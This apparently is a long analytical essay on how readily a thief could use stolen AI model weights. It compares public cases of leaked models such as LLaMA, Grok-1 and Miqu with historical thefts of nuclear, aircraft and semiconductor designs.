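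Grok-1 came with its tokenizer and about 77 kilobytes of Python, by the count in RepoPilot's *grok-1*. The code is tiny next to the 318 gigabytes of weights, but without it arki05 would have had to work out the scaling steps and the choice of experts by experiment.

Getting a model running can be difficult even when its owner has published the weights. xAI later released the weights of Grok-2, and volunteers added support for it to llama.cpp around September 2025. The log in llama.cpp's *add grok-2 support* records a fix for invalid sequences in the vocabulary, support for a substitute vocabulary from the community, and more than one attempt at joining the split expert tensors. One entry ends with "still not working", though the volunteers eventually succeeded.

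### One or two programmers and a crowd

One person with a good graphics card was enough to get the leaked LLaMA running. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user, David Rose, who had the smallest model working on 4 March in about 22 GB of graphics memory but was "not sure about that first answer". LLaMA was a base model, so an odd answer could have come from a faulty set-up or from the lack of post-training, and a beginner would have had trouble telling which.

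Four days later, The Register's *LLaMA drama as Meta's mega language model leaks* still warned that getting the model running wasn't straightforward for people without experience of such systems. By 11 March, when Willison described the leak in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Gerganov had written llama.cpp to run LLaMA on a laptop. The smallest model takes up only about 4 GB when stored at 4 bits per weight.

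The same program, llama.cpp, made the later cases much easier. Grok-1 needed six sets of changes to it, four by arki05 and two by Gerganov. Even at about 4.5 bits per weight, the model would fill nearly 180 GB and need a very expensive workstation. In *17th March 2024*, Willison (2024) estimated that the original files would need 320 GB of graphics memory. A state with a server room could have run those files without waiting for the smaller version.

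A secretive team would therefore lose less by working alone than the number of enthusiasts suggests. One or two skilled programmers did the essential work on LLaMA and Grok-1, building on public software that the team could also download. The other enthusiasts were more useful afterwards, because thousands of people with different computers and questions find faults that a small group misses, such as the wrong ε in Llama 2. A secret team can read such reports about public models, but it can't ask strangers for help with a stolen one.

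Volunteers also work on whatever interests them. LLaMA attracted so many volunteers partly because it was very good for its time. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that it beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests. People put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta's takedown requests didn't stop the work. A government can instead pay its engineers, and by 2026 it can give them coding agents, which nobody had in comparable form when these models became available.

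### How close the copies came

Image models allow an unusually strict check of whether a copy is running correctly. They start from random noise, which is fixed by a number called the seed. Given the same prompt, seed and settings, a faithful copy should draw almost the same picture as the paid service. *NovelAI Tutorial* marked one method of turning noise into a picture as "working partially" and two more as still under test. Punctuation was part of the trouble, because AUTOMATIC1111's program reads brackets as an instruction to emphasise the words inside. Users had to put a backslash before each bracket to match NovelAI's result. This is the same kind of mistake as a slightly wrong chat format, but much easier to see.

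Features of the paid product took longer to copy. On 9 November, about a month after the leak, novelai.dev noted that someone had worked out what NovelAI's Variation button did. The button sent the picture back through the model with the strength of the changes fixed at 0.8.

One user ran the 4-bit version of Miqu on EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions in dialogue. It scored 83.5, above Mistral Medium (Mistral's best paid model at the time) and every other model except GPT-4, according to a post in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024). The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes other early tests in which Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, and sometimes Mistral Medium. These scores don't measure how much ability Miqu lost to quantization, because Miqu was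 an older model than Mistral Medium. Measuring that loss would require the full-precision weights, which never leaked.

The missing precision didn't stop people from modifying Miqu. A user called 152334H expanded the compressed numbers to a format suitable for training, which makes the file larger without restoring the lost detail. Somebody else trained that version further, and *Senku 70B Full GGUF* reports that it scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a small gain on a single test. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a 120-layer model made by stacking layers 1–40, 21–60 and 41–80 of Miqu. A thief who got only a compressed serving copy could also modify it, though the results would probably be somewhat worse than with the original.

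Mensch also described the leaked copy as watermarked. The watermark may be how Mistral traced it to a customer, although Mensch didn't explain this in his post. It evidently didn't stop the model from working.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

No well-documented leak of a major model's weights seems to have followed Miqu. The closest case was a leaked configuration. On 1 August 2025, *Leak suggests OpenAIs open-source AI model release is imminent* (Daws, 2025) reported that deleted repositories and configuration files pointed to an OpenAI model with up to 120 billion parameters and 128 experts. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed the number of experts in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) and released the model with its tokenizer, chat-format software and working code, so nobody had to reconstruct it from the leak.

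The configuration alone might not have been enough for that. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* describes attention sinks in the finished model, learned values that let an attention head largely ignore earlier tokens. Outsiders could not have inferred these from the number of layers and experts.

Anthropic had several leaks in 2026, but none is known to have included weights. Besides the source code of Claude Code, it exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents through a wrong setting in its publishing system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*. In April a group of outsiders reached the restricted model Mythos, reportedly by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The headline calls this a leak, but the group was using the model on somebody else's machines rather than running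 a copy, so it didn't have to supply chips, an engine or a chat format.

### From these models to a frontier model of 2026

Known leaks are a biased sample. People who leak a model usually want others to use it, so they pick files that work. Miqu's leaker had a copy that Mistral had prepared for customers. A thief who broke into a storage server might get files that are much harder to use. If a spy agency stole a model and then failed to run it, the public would probably never hear about it.

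Size is the most obvious difference, but it affects the cost of hardware more than it affects the software. K3 has about nine times as many parameters as Grok-1 and 400 times as many as the smallest LLaMA. But Grok-1 used about 79 billion parameters for each token, a quarter of its total, compared with K3's 104 billion, so the amount of calculation per token has grown much less than the memory needed to hold the model. The way engines must spread a model over many chips has changed more, and none of the four cases required a hobbyist to do that from scratch.

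The four models also ran on graphics cards or ordinary processors that hobbyists could buy or rent. Outsiders didn't have to port any of them from Google TPUs or Amazon Trainium chips, or replace an inference engine that only the developer had seen. Grok-1's JAX code posed a mild version of that problem, but xAI had published the code.

It was also easier to get acceptable results from the older language models. LLaMA and Grok-1 had no chat format to get wrong, and people mostly judged Miqu by single answers. People expect a 2026 model to work through hundreds of steps, where a format fault like Kimi K2's can ruin the result. A thief who has the code and a model of fairly ordinary design might get sensible text in about the five days it took with Grok-1, or sooner with coding agents. But that figure is a poor guide to how soon the thief would have an agent as reliable as the developer's own.

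## What thieves of weapon designs still had to make and learn

In the best-documented thefts of weapon designs, the thief got excellent information and still needed years to produce a working copy. Much of the delay came from a lack of materials and factories, and some came from a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing and that documents do not fully convey. Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but few could write instructions that would let a beginner ride on the first attempt.

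### A laser that nobody could build from paper

*The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins's classic study of tacit knowledge, concerns scientists who were mostly willing to share what they knew. It traces how a new kind of gas laser spread to British laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed their staff in depth.

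Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, although several had tried. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked at one. Even after a visit, the first attempt often failed, and more visits and calls followed. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it didn't work, and they gave up when they couldn't find out why.

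Part of the trouble was that the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British laboratory couldn't machine them that precisely. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

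Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing details. One at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. A thief with a laboratory's private files might therefore do better than someone who had only the published articles. But Collins counted internal reports among the written sources that had not been enough.

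### Extending the argument to nuclear weapons

In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to the atomic bomb, in a paper that became a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They argued that if the world stopped making nuclear weapons for two generations, the skill would die with the designers, and a later generation would more or less have to reinvent the bomb even with the documents.

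Their first evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists had the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had guessed that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because practical jobs such as casting explosives and shaping plutonium proved so hard.

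MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who told them that a new designer needs about five years to become useful. The laboratories' computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, but designers still thought a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured yield. One designer had tried to put all the judgment the work requires into a secret textbook and failed. Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress how much experience matters. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, but point out that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

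Then there is the record of later bomb programmes:

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Had people from an earlier programme? | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

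Every later programme took longer than the first, including the two that set out to copy it. This is some evidence that tacit knowledge mattered, but several causes affected how long each programme took. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives an incomplete list of what a country needs for a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, chemists, and institutions able to manage a huge building project. Most of these are materials, production plant or skill, and a country can lack one without lacking the others. A delay supports the tacit-knowledge argument only to the extent that a shortage of skill caused it. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they can't tell how long the design work would have taken if the plutonium or uranium had been available from the start.

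### What Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee physicist who went to Los Alamos with a British team and worked on the core of the plutonium bomb. In June 1945, a month before the American test, he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. The Soviets had other stolen material too, and *Notes on Dark Sun* quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of secret reports, most of them American, in the intelligence service's safes after the war. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had a team working on its own bomb but decided that copying the American one would be safer.

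The first shortage was uranium. The Soviet Union's first industrial reactor needed about 150 tonnes, and the Americans had taken control of the main mines in Africa and Canada. Soviet teams found a large stock in defeated Germany, which the Soviets later said had saved them at least a year. Most estimates of the time Fuchs saved them are about the same.

The Soviets also had to build the plants to make plutonium for a bomb like the American one. A reactor makes plutonium slowly from uranium, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. According to the Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2024), the first Soviet experimental reactor started up on 25 December 1946. A full-sized production reactor followed in June 1948, and the bomb test in August 1949. The Rider Institute adds that significant amounts of plutonium were available only weeks before the test,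 as had also been true in America. So a better understanding of the bomb could hardly have brought the test forward by much, because there would not have been enough plutonium.

The Soviet Union could import some of the skill. Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German bomb project, went over to the Soviets with a whole research team, according to the CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In another report, the CIA judged that German scientists had probably sped up Soviet production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, warns that their role is controversial and that Americans in the 1950s tended to credit Soviet achievements to a few captured Germans.

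Nobody with experience of making the bomb itself joined the Soviet team, so the team had to learn how to do it. Khariton asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. The team had a description of the finished explosive charges, but still had to learn how to cast large blocks without flaws and how to make all the charges go off together. The scientists also had little experience of factory production, so in 1948 the project brought in a senior mechanical engineer. Khariton later wrote that the material from Fuchs had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because the Soviet team repeated all the calculations and experiments.

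American and Soviet estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb program are surprisingly similar. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, Gordon Dean, put it at one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Decades later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov told an interviewer that it was one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. All three estimates rest on judgments about how long the program would have taken without spying, and Soviet scientists had reason to give low figures. In the 1990s some of them published secret records to rebut former intelligence officers who were claiming credit for the bomb.

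Britain's programme is a useful comparison because it had the people as well as the information. More than twenty members of the British team had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, with a lot of help from Fuchs, who had had reason to remember everything because he was spying. But each had seen only part of the work, and none knew, for example, how to make a crucible that molten plutonium wouldn't corrode. British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 the atomic programme employed over 5,000 people outside its industrial workforce, more than 1,000 of them on weapons. Its bomb also differed from the American one, partly because the British wanted to finish assembling it in flight.

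### A complete bomber to take apart

A stolen object contains details that a drawing may leave out. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev's design bureau to build a copy, which became the Tu-4. The engineers took one bomber apart and measured and weighed the parts, flew another, and kept the third whole for reference.

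The Soviet engineers had trouble with materials almost at once. American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch, and Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres. A sheet 1/16 of an inch thick is 1.5875 mm, which no Soviet mill made. For many parts, the engineers had to choose slightly thicker or thinner sheet, then check that the aircraft would be neither too heavy nor too weak. Many of the alloys, plastics and cables were also new to Soviet industry.

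The B-29 came with no factory or suppliers, so hundreds of Soviet plants and institutes had to learn to make its components. The effort modernised a good part of the aircraft industry. Tupolev used existing Soviet parts where they were suitable. The engines were Soviet models descended from American designs built under licence before the war, and the guns were Soviet cannon.

Measuring a part gives its size, but not how closely a copy must match that size or how the maker heated and shaped the metal. The engineers had to work out these details by testing, much as the laser builders did with their electrodes.

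The Soviet Union built about 850 Tu-4s, its copy of the American B-29. The first flew in May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. The original B-29 had flown in September 1942, about 25 months after the US Army ordered its prototypes. By that measure, copying saved only about two months, but the comparison is unfair to Tupolev, because Boeing had been studying large bombers for years before the order and Soviet industry was recovering from a devastating war. Without the captured aircraft, the Soviet Union would probably have waited longer for a comparable bomber.

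### Khan's centrifuge designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs for machines that make bomb material, not designs for a bomb. From 1972 he worked for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German group that enriches uranium for power stations. Urenco's centrifuges spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift outwards. Each machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant needs thousands. Khan translated secret documents on an advanced German design, saw how the Dutch made their machines, and went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and the names of Urenco's suppliers.

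The suppliers' names may have been as valuable as the drawings. Pakistan lacked the special steel and high-strength aluminium for the spinning parts, and it had no factories that could make the precision tubes, vacuum equipment and power supplies. Khan's buyers got much of what they needed from European companies that already made it, because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than the parts.

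Skill took longer. A rotor that is slightly out of balance can tear itself apart at full speed, and the machines then have to run together for months. Khan knew the metals and had seen working centrifuges, which was more than the Soviet bomb designers could say, but one metallurgist couldn't replace Urenco's whole staff. Pakistan enriched a little uranium in 1978 and reached weapon-grade material only in the early 1980s, so the gap between the theft and a useful product was six years or more. (Its first announced nuclear test came in 1998, but politics explains most of that wait.)

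Pakistan also seems to have received a bomb design. American officials have said that China gave it detailed plans of a warhead that China had already tested. One official reportedly said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Pakistan still needed several years to master the system that compresses the core.

Khan later sold centrifuge technology to other countries. The historian David Kaiser points out in a lecture that this trade combined equipment with trained people, "the most dangerous combination" for spreading nuclear weapons. Iraq's programme, which began in the mid-1970s, had far fewer trained people. It bought furnaces, a press for shaping explosives and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but still had no bomb when the Gulf War ended in 1991. An Israeli air raid on its reactor in 1981 was one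 cause, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also blame a lack of skilled staff, which held back both uranium enrichment and weapon design.

### Three physicists with a library

If design were the main obstacle to building a bomb, new physicists without access to secrets should have made little progress. The Livermore laboratory in California tested this in the Nth Country Experiment, which began in the spring of 1964. The National Security Archive (2025) gives the fullest account. Livermore asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, to design a bomb using only published literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could ask the laboratory to run calculations or hypothetical experiments, but only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

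They chose to design a plutonium bomb, the more difficult kind, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and finished the design in December 1966. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) puts the total effort at about three person-years, almost half of it spent writing reports. Decades later, Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, had told them that the bomb, if built, would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

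The evidence doesn't show that anyone can design a nuclear weapon, though people often cite this experiment as proof. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment*, notes that the government has blacked out every passage that would show whether the design was sound. In the parts of the official critique that can still be read, the reviewers are mostly sceptical. Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' numbers, and the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes the reviewers' view that confidence in the predicted size of the explosion was "unwarranted". Wellerstein guesses that the explosion would have been a few kilotons at most. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three would have managed it.

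Even so, a few capable people reached a plausible design with a small fraction of the effort that every real programme needed, which counts against the idea that design is the hard part of building a bomb. But the experiment left out the production of nuclear material, the engineering and the manufacturing, so it didn't test the practical skills that gave the Soviet and British teams so much trouble. The physicists estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. For a small country in the 1960s, that was a much bigger obstacle than paying three physicists. Frank thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to pass on.

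### Why the thieves succeeded anyway

The obvious objection to the tacit-knowledge argument is that the thieves succeeded. The Soviet Union had its bomb in four years and its bomber in two, and Pakistan got its enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi note, against their own argument, that the first tests of the overseas bomb programmes all seem to have worked. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed even though its staff could read the Los Alamos documents. But Livermore was testing a new kind of core, while the Soviets and the British had started from a design they knew would explode.

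The Soviets also learned from stolen information what not to try. The Americans had pursued both uranium and plutonium, and two ways of setting off the bomb. In 1944 they had to abandon one combination of material and method after much work. The Soviets could prioritise plutonium and the proven design, and didn't have to build a uranium plant as quickly. This may have saved them more money and labour than time.

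People could also learn this without stealing it. In August 1945 the US government published a history of the project that named both bomb materials and described how the project made them. Officials argued afterwards about how much harm such openness did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, worried most about technical secrets, while critics thought it was the general outline that saved a rival time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who sided with the critics. If Gordin is right, the published history offered some of the benefit usually credited to Fuchs.

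Thieves can also bring skill from related work. Khariton had studied explosives during the war, and a country with nuclear power stations already has people who can handle uranium and plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that such people would shorten the job, and that someone content with a crude weapon might skip much of what the large programmes did. South Africa's small programme did this to some extent.

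Their argument still supports the fairly modest claim that missing skill delayed determined governments without stopping them. In the Soviet case, the delay overlapped with making plutonium, which took even longer. Kaiser's observation that every other country took longer than the United States is weaker evidence than it sounds, since none had America's money and undamaged factories, and few were in as much of a hurry.

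The skill also stayed with the countries that acquired it. The United States needed seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China only three, although China had needed nine years for its first bomb. (France, at eight years, was the exception.)

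## Stolen chip designs, and how weight files compare

A chip design, like a bomb design, describes something the thief still has to make, and very few factories can make the most advanced chips. The chip industry also makes the accelerators that run frontier models, so how hard the industry is to copy directly affects a thief of weights.

### From a design file to a working chip

Designers first describe a chip's logic in a language that looks like computer code. Software then turns this description into a layout, a file with the exact shapes in every layer of the chip. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends its layouts to manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC.

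The shapes are so small that light blurs them, so engineers distort them in advance to compensate. A mask maker then writes each layer's pattern onto a plate called a mask. An advanced chip can need more than 80 masks, and a set can cost tens of millions of dollars. The factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto it, and uses that pattern to etch away or add material. Repeating this for every layer takes many hundreds of steps and about three months.

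Some of the finished chips don't work. A simple estimate of the yield, the share that do, is

yield = exp(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of such chips have no defects. With 0.5, fewer than 2% do. Manufacturers can sell some imperfect chips by switching off the damaged parts, but a factory with five times as many defects would still lose most of its output. The design file contains nothing that would help it find the causes.

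The layout also suits only one factory's process. Before designers start, the factory gives them rules for how narrow and how close together the lines can be, and measurements of how its transistors behave. In another factory, some shapes would be impossible to print, and signals would arrive too early or too late. A thief could start again from the logic description, which is easier to adapt to another factory, but redoing the layout of a big chip can take a skilled team a year or more. Sending the stolen layout to the original factory would avoid that work, but the factory would probably recognise the design.

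### Two thefts of factory secrets

The manufacturing process is therefore the more valuable thing to steal. Samsung spent about five years and 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.1 billion) developing its 10-nanometre-class process for DRAM, the main working memory in computers, according to TechSpot. South Korean prosecutors say former employees took it to CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. A court sentenced one of them, identified as Jeon, to seven years in prison for passing on more than 600 manufacturing steps for $2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison*. Kim, a former department head, also received seven years, according to DIGITIMES.

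CXMT began mass production in 2023, seven years after its founding. VnExpress's *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports that CXMT's documents were a 98.2% match for Samsung's, and that CXMT also obtained process secrets from another Korean company, SK hynix, in June 2020. The theft worked, and prosecutors estimated it cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone.

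Having the list of steps wasn't enough, though. Wccftech's *Former Samsung Executives And Employees Charged For Leaking Billion-Dollar 10nm DRAM Tech* quotes the prosecutors' finding that a former Samsung employee had "corrected and verified the information". Small errors add up over so many steps. If each of 600 steps ruins one chip in a thousand, 55% survive, but if each ruins one in a hundred, only about one chip in 400 does. CXMT hired people who knew the process, and local governments invested 2.6 trillion won, more than Samsung had spent developing the process. That money presumably paid for much besides development, so the figures don't show that copying cost more than inventing.

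In Taiwan, the secrets went to a company that already had the skill to use them. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes etching machines for chip factories. According to the indictment described by the Taipei Times (2026), Chen got former colleagues to supply TSMC secrets from 2023 to 2025, and Tokyo Electron used them to improve its machines and win orders for TSMC's newest process. Good Morning America reported that Chen received a ten-year sentence in April 2026. The court fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$50 million and ordered it to pay TSMC NT$100 million. TSMC had said during the investigation that the secrets reached no third party, according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*. Tokyo Electron only had to adjust a machine it already made, a much smaller job than CXMT's.

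### The lithography machine

The machines that project the patterns are even harder to copy than the process. For the finest patterns, factories use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), made by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML sells such machines. They took almost twenty years to develop, and each weighs about 180 tons and sells for about $250 million, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. ASML says it has never sold one to China.

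A team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025, according to a Reuters report carried in Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The prototype fills most of a factory floor and produces EUV light. A source told Reuters that the project would have been impossible without the ASML engineers' knowledge, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. The recruits reportedly include ASML's former head of light-source technology. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reported in August that the prototype had still made no chips, about a year and a half after it was finished. Even for the older kind of lithography machine, Chinese makers were aiming for five a year, compared with ASML's 130.

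In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. Its output is 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The machines ASML first sold for mass production had sources of about 250 watts, so the same exposure would take about 17 times as long with Langdao's source. Langdao expects to sell it in three to five years. The experts consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks such announcements may be meant to persuade the US that export controls are pointless.

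Lohn used EUV as an example in testimony to the congressional commission. Lohn argued that building the machine is difficult even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running when something breaks takes decades of experience "encoded in the minds of teams of engineers". Lohn expects hackers to be able to get more of that experience from the records that companies now keep for their AI agents.

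Lohn gives no example of such a theft, so it is hard to say how much it would help. The laser builders Collins studied often didn't know which details mattered, so they would have left some out of any instructions. A complete log of what engineers did and what the machine measured might include such details anyway. It would be less useful for skills that depend on touch or preparing materials by hand.

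AI companies may be more exposed to this than ASML, because almost all of their work happens on computers. If a developer's agents help run its servers, the agents' records could show how engineers fixed a faulty chat format or tuned a kernel. A thief who took those records along with the weights would have some of the help that Moonshot gave the makers of vLLM.

### Has copying become harder?

The international security scholars Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons are much harder to copy than they were a century ago. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with one another in more ways, and engineers learn to prevent this mostly by building and testing. In their view, a country gains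 from copying only if it already has suitable laboratories, factories and staff, and if the original maker's knowledge spreads easily, and complexity has made both conditions less likely.

They compare two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain launched a new type of battleship, the Dreadnought, in 1906. Germany matched it within three to five years and surpassed it in some respects, partly because its steel and chemical companies could apply what they already knew. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 in 2017. By then its hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters, and it had obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia. Yet the J-20 was easier to detect than the F-22 and had weaker engines, although China had spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. Each J-20 cost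 an estimated $100–120 million, compared with $143 million for an F-22.

Even the original maker of a product can lose the ability to make it. In 2017 the US Air Force looked into restarting F-22 production, which had ended six years earlier, and found it would cost $10 billion. The American nuclear weapons programme needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a warhead material from the 1980s, because it had kept few records and most of the experts had left. Fogbank is better evidence of lost skill, because much of the F-22 money would presumably have gone on tools and suppliers.

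Reynolds (2024), in *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, reached a similar conclusion from three cases in which China stole American military technology between the 1980s and the early 2010s. China saved time and money by taking more risk, but never matched the performance of the original. Three cases are a small sample, and the evidence on the J-20 fighter is dated, since China has now built the plane in large numbers and with its own engines.

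Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the article in the same journal, in an exchange titled *Correspondence*. Michael Horowitz had earlier taken nearly the opposite view. He warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products, because armed forces could then quickly reverse-engineer one another's systems. *Engines of Power* (2021) describes a similar argument that military uses of AI will spread fast if they stay close to civilian ones. It also predicts that AI's largest military effects will come only after a long delay, so getting the technology early may not bring an early advantage.

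The two views fit different technologies. Stealth coatings and fighter engines have few civilian uses, so anyone copying them has to develop the skills for that purpose. Language models are commercial products that run on commercial chips, often with free software, so Horowitz's warning fits them much better.

### Weight files beside the other designs

| Stolen thing | Description or product? | What must the thief make? | What skill does it take? | Can the thief test the result at once? | What does a second copy cost? |
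|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Description | Plutonium or enriched uranium, explosive charges, and the plants to produce them | Running reactors, working metals, casting explosives | No, the material alone takes years | Another core, and the plant time to make it |
| Aircraft | A product if captured whole, a description if stolen as drawings | Every part, often with new alloys and engines | Precise manufacturing across hundreds of factories | The captured one flies, but a copy takes years | Nearly the price of the first, over $100 million for a modern fighter |
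| Chip design | Description | Masks and chips, in a factory whose process fits the design | Tuning hundreds of process steps | In simulation, yes; in silicon, after months | A few hundred dollars for the silicon, once the factory works |
| Weight file | Product, though it needs software and chips to run | Any missing code, tokenizer or settings | Running and adapting inference software | Yes, with chips and a working set-up | A disk, plus more chips to run both copies at once |

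The weight file has a large advantage over the other three. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's point that the weights result from many costly inputs, including computing power, processed data and better algorithms. The thief doesn't have to repeat any of that work. The copy is also exact, which a checksum can confirm. It needs no changes like those Tupolev's engineers made when they had to choose a different thickness of metal for many parts of their bomber.

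A thief can also test settings for stolen weights much faster than a chip factory can test changes to its process. Trying all 360 combinations of settings for a conventional model would take 60 hours at ten minutes each, while a factory would need 90 years to try 360 changes one after another at three months each. Real factories test many changes in parallel, which narrows the gap, but a thief of weights can still make more attempts in a day than a chip engineer can in a year. Fast tests help less if the model has unpublished layers.

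Gilli and Gilli's point about complexity doesn't apply to running a stolen model. Nobody fully understands how a model's trillions of parameters work together, but running it doesn't require that understanding. The weights are more like an F-22's flight software than the aircraft itself. An exact copy of that software would work in another F-22, but the thief couldn't buy one, whereas accelerators are on general sale. A model written for Google's TPUs is somewhere in between, because the thief probably can't buy TPUs but can adapt the software to another chip.

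The argument against treating weights as a finished product is that they are useless without those chips. A thief who had to make the accelerators would gain less from stolen weights than from a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union built its first reactor for producing plutonium within three years of the end of the Second World War, while only ASML has brought to market the EUV machines used to make advanced chips.

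To run stolen weights, a thief needs only the chips, and can buy, rent or smuggle them. Eight accelerators fit in one server, and thousands of ordinary businesses have a reason to order them. A country couldn't get a plutonium plant that way. But countries do sometimes obtain even highly specialised equipment secretly. Gilli and Gilli describe how a spy ring told the Soviet Union how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union secretly bought suitable machines from a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba.

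China also makes its own accelerators without EUV, using older machines to print fine patterns in several passes. This raises costs and lowers yields, which limits how many chips China can make and therefore how many copies of a stolen model it could run.

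## What different thieves would gain

China could run far more copies of a stolen model than a gang with one server, but a copy adds little if the thief could have used a free model that is nearly as good. Any advantage also disappears once the free models catch up. A rough formula for the thief's gain is

gain = N × (v − a) × T

N is the number of copies the thief can run, and v is the value of a day's work by one copy. a is the value of the work the best alternative would do on the same chips. T is the number of days the stolen model stays ahead.

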